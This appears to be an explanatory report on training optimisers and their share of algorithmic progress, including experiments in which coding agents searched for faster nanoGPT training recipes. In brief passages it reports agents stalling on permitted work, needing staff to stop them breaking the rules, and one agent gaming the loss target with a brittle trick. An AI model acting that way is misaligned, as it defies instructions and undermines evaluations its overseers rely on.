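Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by the same amount, η. Its momentum averages roughly the last 100 gradients, but the newest gradient counts for 10% when Lion computes the step, instead of 1%. Lion stores one number per weight, half as many as AdamW.

Chen and colleagues reported that Lion reduced compute by factors of up to 5 for image classifiers, 2.3 for image generators and 2 for small language models. But in their largest language runs, with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, Lion had the same perplexity as Adafactor throughout training. In Wen and colleagues' comparison of tuned optimisers, Lion was slightly slower than AdamW.

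The search also could not have found Shampoo, because its 45 functions did not include the operations that such methods need.

### Two coding agents on the optimiser track

Lion's search made random changes. A coding agent, which is a language model that can write and run programs, can instead read papers, choose a change for a reason and interpret the result. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two such agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, worked on the optimiser track for two weeks. They did about 10,000 training runs, which used about 14,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H200s, or about 1.4 per run.

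Claude Code's best recipe reached the target loss in 2,930 steps and Codex's in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990. The best public result at the start of the experiment was 3,225 steps, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, so human contestants saved 235 steps while the experiment ran. The agents could read the human contestants' submissions.

The main ideas in the winning recipe came from people. The recipe used Contra-Muon and a way of damping changes in the size of the weights, both from the same human contributor, and applied SOAP to some of the matrices. The agent combined these methods and chose the settings, such as a Muon learning rate of 0.0375, compared with 0.025 in the tuned Muon entry. It also removed parts that made the recipe worse, which saved about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record.

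In one phase, Prime Intellect required the agents to check that each idea was new before trying it. Neither agent improved on the baseline in that phase.

The agents also failed in more ordinary ways. Claude Code repeatedly said it had run out of options and waited for instructions, although it had been told to continue without them. It lost about 22 hours this way in the first phase. Codex rarely paused, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. It also stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down.

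Both agents sometimes rejected an optimiser without retuning its learning rate. Prime Intellect's example is Shampoo and SOAP in the first phase, though SOAP later became part of both agents' best recipes. The search was not fully autonomous, because staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it breaking the rules.

### Eighteen models without the internet

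The follow-up, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, tested 18 models in 153 runs. Each run had eight H200 chips and no internet access, so an agent could not copy other contestants' latest submissions. The agents started from the track's tuned Muon, which needed 3,290 steps under a slightly stricter test than the track's own. The latest record claimed by humans was 2,600 steps. The table shows six of the models.

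| Model | Best after 24 hours (steps) | Final best (steps) | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 |

Fable 5's recipe was 1.21 times as fast as the baseline in steps, compared with 1.27 times for the human claim. Its winning run took about 1,700 chip-hours, an eighth of the total for the May experiment. The models may still have known many of the ideas from their training data. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models arrived at the same ideas, including better preconditioning, limits on the size of weights and updates, and averaging the weights near the end of training. All of these resembled published methods.

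The best models stood out mainly for how carefully they experimented. Weaker models rejected ideas after one poor run or because of their own bugs. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests with three random seeds and retested rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. One late retest by Fable 5 saved 31 steps.

In 42 runs, the agent found that the loss varies between runs of the same recipe even with the same seed, though much less than when the seed changes. Comparing two recipes on the same seed can therefore reveal smaller differences with the same compute.

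The ranking partly reflects luck and the length of the runs. After 24 hours Fable 5 led Opus 5 by 35 steps, but two runs of the same model typically differed by 54. Fable 5's final lead of 194 steps is much larger, but its run lasted three times as long. Prime Intellect usually gave a model at least three attempts and continued only the most promising, so the table shows each model at its best.

### An optimiser designed by agents

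*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divided the design of an optimiser among four agents. One proposed hypotheses, one turned them into programs, one tested the programs and one reviewed the results. The agents worked in a small programming language that includes the polar factor, so their search could build on Muon.

The resulting optimiser, RS-MR, evens out the rows of the momentum before orthogonalising it, then shrinks each block of the update by an amount that depends on how well the block agrees with the gradient. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 3.1 billion tokens, about a seventh of the Chinchilla-optimal amount, the loss was 0.798 bits per byte with RS-MR, 0.803 with Muon and 0.898 with AdamW.

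By the usual rule of thumb, RS-MR's lead over Muon is equivalent to a compute speedup of about 1.12 times. But the same rule would make Muon more than nine times as efficient as AdamW, while careful comparisons find 1.1 to 1.4 times. The rule exaggerates differences in runs this short, but not by enough to explain that gap. AdamW's settings were probably poor, and Muon's may have been too. The paper's main text doesn't describe tuning each optimiser separately or repeating runs.

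This is a particular concern for RS-MR because its extra factors can only shrink Muon's update, so it takes smaller steps than Muon at the same learning rate. If Muon's learning rate was too high for this model, lowering it might have given much of the same gain. Evening out the rows before orthogonalising is unlikely to explain the lead, since it barely helped in Zhang and Lin's tests.

### Searches over the whole training recipe

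Other experiments let agents change more than the optimiser. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave several agent systems 100 experiments for each of nine goals, one of which was to reach a set quality in as few weight updates as possible. Each experiment trained a small language model for up to ten minutes on one chip. The best system cut the number of updates from 761 to 267. A conventional tuning program that could only adjust a fixed list of settings cut it to 753.

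The speedup of 2.9 times is not comparable with those from the optimiser track, because the agents could change the model itself, the quality target was slightly easier than the original recipe's result, and every run used the same random seed.

The researchers then had an agent combine discoveries from all nine goals and trained the result for an hour. The training loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original recipe with the same amount of computation. That is a compute speedup of about 1.8 times by the usual rule, but the speedup includes the effect of changes to the model, so the optimiser's share is unknown.

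The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a similar experiment on nanochat, a small training program that he had already tuned by hand. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports that an agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 improvements, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The improvements included better averaging settings for AdamW, a better weight-decay schedule and corrections to the model. Those found with 12 layers also worked with 24, though this was not a controlled study.

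### Will cheap experiments keep the gains coming?

Automated search could find better optimisers because small training runs give a numerical score within about an hour, and an agent can do hundreds of them unsupervised. Muon came out of a small contest that scored runs like these. If agents can search faster than people, they might find more methods like it.

So far, though, automated search has not always been good value. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave six agents up to $10,000 each to spend on the main modded-nanoGPT contest, which measures training time instead of steps. In retests, the best two agents' changes made training 1% and 1.5% faster. METR very roughly estimates that human contributors need $2,500 of labour for each 1%. By that estimate, $10,000 spent on people would have made training about 4% faster. Chip time made up 70–90% of most agents' spending,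 and a more economical set-up would reduce that cost.

**Random noise** becomes a bigger problem as the number of trials grows. If an agent on the optimiser track tries 100 changes that make no difference, with one run each, chance alone will typically make the best one look about 0.003 better than average. Near the end of training, that is worth about 50 steps, almost as much as the agents' lead over the human record in May. Averaging eight runs of each change would reduce this false gain to about 20 steps. In METR's experiment, two older models appeared to make progress, but all of it disappeared on retesting.

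**Overfitting** can occur even when a gain is real. One of METR's agents stopped updating the feed-forward layers once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The contest's maintainer judged this too brittle to accept. Some settings have the opposite effect on a new task. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent found that label smoothing lowered the accuracy of a small image classifier by 0.13 percentage points. In a larger model on a harder data set, it raised accuracy by 0.30 points. The agent did not recheck its earlier choices until a person prompted it.

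An agent that kept only what helped on the track would also have thrown away NorMuon, whose benefit showed up only in larger models.

**Confirming a result at scale** takes far more computation than finding it. A run on the optimiser track takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. One of NVIDIA's runs with 72 billion parameters took about 5 × 10²², equivalent to about 33,000 track runs, which is over three times the number Prime Intellect's agents made in two weeks. A comparison at that scale needs at least two of these large runs. Testing in stages, as Lion's inventors did, is more manageable. Training a model with 1.2 billion parameters to the Chinchilla length takes about as much computation as 115 track runs, so a developer could test a few candidates at that size before trying one on a much larger model.

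Automated search will therefore probably keep producing small gains, but the number that reach large training runs will depend on how many a developer can check. An advance like Muon would require more original ideas than these agents have shown. That may change, since part of the problem seems to be that agents rarely try to find such ideas. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents had to improve the training algorithms in ten research projects. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 122 changed how the model learns. These scored almost twice as well on average as the other 141, and setting the agents to reason for longer raised the share of such submissions from 8% to 64%.

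Agents could be useful sooner for tuning baselines. They are good at long searches over settings, which many optimiser papers skipped for AdamW. Giving the old and new optimisers the same automated search would make some published gains disappear, but developers could be more confident in the rest.

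## How much do optimisers contribute to the fall in training cost?

Better optimisers probably account for only a small part of the fall in training cost. By one central estimate, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about sixfold a year. At that rate, switching to an optimiser 1.4 times as efficient is equivalent to about ten weeks of progress. Optimisers make up a larger share if we exclude better data and post-training, which account for much of the overall fall.

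### What counts as algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the number of operations needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers can rarely observe it directly, so they usually take the rise in ability and subtract what the growth in compute should have produced. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. What remains covers everything except compute:

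- architecture, such as the transformer's replacement of earlier designs
- the choice and filtering of training text
- scaling choices, such as how to divide compute between a larger model and more text
- training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers
- optimisers and their settings.

The sixfold estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, then related ability to training compute:

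ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the training recipe. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a recipe but differ in compute. It averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

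This figure is very uncertain, mostly because of k. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall a year, and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold fall. The full range is 1 to 50. The calculation also assumes that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs.

Other estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues earlier found efficiency gains of about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, in pretraining alone. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI research institute MIRI, estimates gains of 16 to 60 times a year from 2023 to 2025. It includes training after pretraining, and follows the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds gains of about 1.6 times a year with the data and model size held fixed.

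Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

Much of that progress may have come after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. A better pretraining optimiser cannot explain that rise. Kaplan's statement is therefore evidence that algorithms in general play a large role, but it is little evidence about optimisers.

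The pace may also have changed recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This trend includes the growth in compute, so we can't tell from it how much of the acceleration came from better algorithms. If algorithmic progress did speed up, a given optimiser gain now represents fewer months of progress than the sixfold rate implies.

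The price of using a model is separate from the cost of training it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Those prices also reflect competition and cheaper chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a fall of about threefold a year for open models after removing the effect of cheaper chips. A training optimiser is not used when a customer runs the finished model, so it can lower the price only indirectly, for example by letting a smaller model reach the same quality.

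### What share goes to optimisers?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the causes of the gains from 2012 to 2023, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had earlier put at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, swapped individual components for alternatives, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

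| Change | Compute speedup |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Adam to AdamW | About 1 |
| Normalising signals before each layer's computation instead of after | 1.87 |
| Newer method of encoding word order | 1.44 |
| Newer activation function | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedule | Less than 1.05 |

Multiplying these figures together overstates the combined effect of the changes. When the researchers reversed four of them at once (normalisation, the encoding of word order, activation and schedule), the resulting model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 3.55 times.

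Most of the historical gain in training efficiency came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. The other was the better balance between model size and amount of training text that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute budgets, the first change made training 352 times more efficient and the second a further 3.7 times. They estimate a combined gain of 3,360 times from all the changes they could account for.

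Because these gains multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms. Two tenfold gains, for example, each supply half of a hundredfold gain. On this measure, the two large changes supply 88% of the 3,360-fold total. Gundlach and colleagues do not give optimisers a separate share, but the 1.67-fold gain from AdamW corresponds to about 6%:

ln(1.67) / ln(3,360) = 0.51 / 8.12 = 0.06

The total is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters. If the difference between the scaling exponents of LSTMs and transformers were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860 times. The optimiser's share would still be only 5% to 8%. That share covers only Adam and AdamW, because the analysis stops in 2023, a year before Muon.

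Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, divide later gains only between data and changes to the model or its training. They paired model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data gave a 12-fold compute speedup, and all the other changes together gave a 3.7-fold speedup. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had argued from experience, without detailed evidence, that much of the progress came from data.

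The 3.7-fold gain from model changes over six years is about 1.24-fold a year, and optimisers account for only part of it. The newest recipe in the comparison, for the open model OLMo-2, still used AdamW, so the gain does not include Muon. If switching to Muon makes training 1.4 times as efficient, that one change equals about a quarter of the six-year gain on a logarithmic scale. A better optimiser can therefore be one of the more valuable changes a developer can make to the training method, even if optimisers are a minor source of total progress.

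Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less in larger models, which have more capacity to absorb poor text. If so, model changes would account for a larger share of the fall in training cost for commercial-scale training runs, though the pair's experiments cannot show how much larger.

### Converting a speedup into months

A speedup can be expressed as the time that overall progress would take to deliver the same saving:

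months = 12 × ln(speedup) / ln(yearly rate)

For a speedup of 1.4 times and a sixfold yearly rate, this gives 12 × 0.336 / 1.792, or about 2.3 months. The table shows the same calculation for four of the published rates.

| Compute speedup | 1.6× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.4 months | 1.0 months | 0.6 months | 0.3 months |
| 1.4 | 8.6 months | 3.7 months | 2.3 months | 1.0 months |
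| 2 | 17.7 months | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.0 months |

If training cost falls sixfold a year, a developer who switches from AdamW to Muon and gains a speedup of 1.1 to 1.4 times is about three to ten weeks ahead of an otherwise identical rival that stays with AdamW.

The column to use depends on the question. The sixfold rate includes data and later training, so it is better for estimating how far a new optimiser moves a whole company ahead. Experiments on optimisers usually keep the text and the model the same, so Gundlach's rate of 1.6 is the closer comparison for judging how much optimisers matter among improvements to the training method. At that rate, a 1.4-fold gain is more than eight months of progress.

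### One switch or a steady rate?

A better optimiser saves compute in every later run, but it raises the rate of progress only once. If a developer adopts Muon this year and changes nothing else, next year's run will be no more efficient than this year's. To produce a sixfold fall every year by themselves, optimisers would have to deliver new gains continually, each on top of the last:

| Size of each gain | Gains needed per year | Time between gains |
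|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18.8 | 19 days |
| 1.4 | 5.3 | 10 weeks |
| 2 | 2.6 | 4.6 months |

Better optimisers seem to account for only a small part of the sixfold yearly fall in training cost. AdamW appeared in 2017 and was still the usual choice when Muon arrived in 2024. On a generous reading of the recent evidence, Muon made training 1.4 times as efficient as with AdamW, and later methods improved on Muon by another 1.2 times, all within about two years. That comes to 1.3 times a year, or about 15% of the sixfold rate on a log scale. Spread over the nine years since AdamW, the same gains come to 1.06 times a year, or about 3%. The 15% is probably too high even for the recent period, because the 1.2 comes from short runs of a small model and leaves out the extra time per step.

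Some inventions keep adding to measured progress long after their discovery. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9 times at one level of loss and 29 times at a lower loss that took more compute to reach. As developers spent more on each run, they gained more from the transformer without inventing anything new.

An optimiser could do the same if it improved the exponent that relates loss to compute. Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference in this exponent between AdamW and gradient descent with momentum, and experiments with Muon on language models have not established a difference either.

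Gains that grow with scale also make the measured rate of improvement depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same recipe. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because their advantage over those stays at a factor of two. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the distortion is small for a company that compares its methods every few months, as Davidson guesses AI companies do. Optimiser gains mostly avoid this problem as long as they stay roughly constant with scale.

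### What a compute multiplier leaves out

These percentages may understate the contribution of optimisers, which can make some training runs possible as well as reduce the compute they need. Patel and Han argue that model research was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, gradients can explode or vanish, memory can run out and training can become too slow. A method that removes one of these obstacles may barely change the compute a small model needs. Gundlach and colleagues likewise note that some changes with modest compute speedups make training much more stable.

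In Gundlach and colleagues' test, gradient descent with momentum came within a factor of 1.67 of AdamW, but only with small batches. They found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with this optimiser on batches of more than 128 sequences.

The paper's 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations is enough to train a model with 10 billion parameters on about 210 billion tokens. If the same limit of 128 sequences of 128 tokens per batch applied to this run, it would need 13 million sequential steps. At one second per step, that would take nearly five months, and adding chips would hardly help. With batches of 4 million tokens, the run would need only about 52,000 steps. The limit may well be looser in longer runs, where the critical batch size is higher, but a compute speedup of 1.67 clearly leaves out much of what Adam contributed.

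Gundlach and colleagues trained both their LSTMs and their transformers with AdamW, so the 352-fold gain from switching to transformers counts entirely as an architectural improvement. If nobody could have trained large transformers without Adam, part of that gain depended on the optimiser, and no calculation can divide it uniquely between architecture and optimiser.

Muon's most plausible hidden benefit is that it tolerates very large batches. If a developer can double the batch size without losing quality, twice as many chips could finish a four-month run in about two months. Total compute would be unchanged, so the compute speedup would be exactly 1, but the developer would have the model about two months sooner. That lead is almost as large as the one a 1.4-fold compute speedup gives at the sixfold rate.

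The argument is weaker for Muon than for Adam. Developers had already trained very large transformers with AdamW, so Muon did not make that scale possible. Muon also introduced a stability problem, growing attention logits, which Moonshot AI had to control before it could train Kimi K2.
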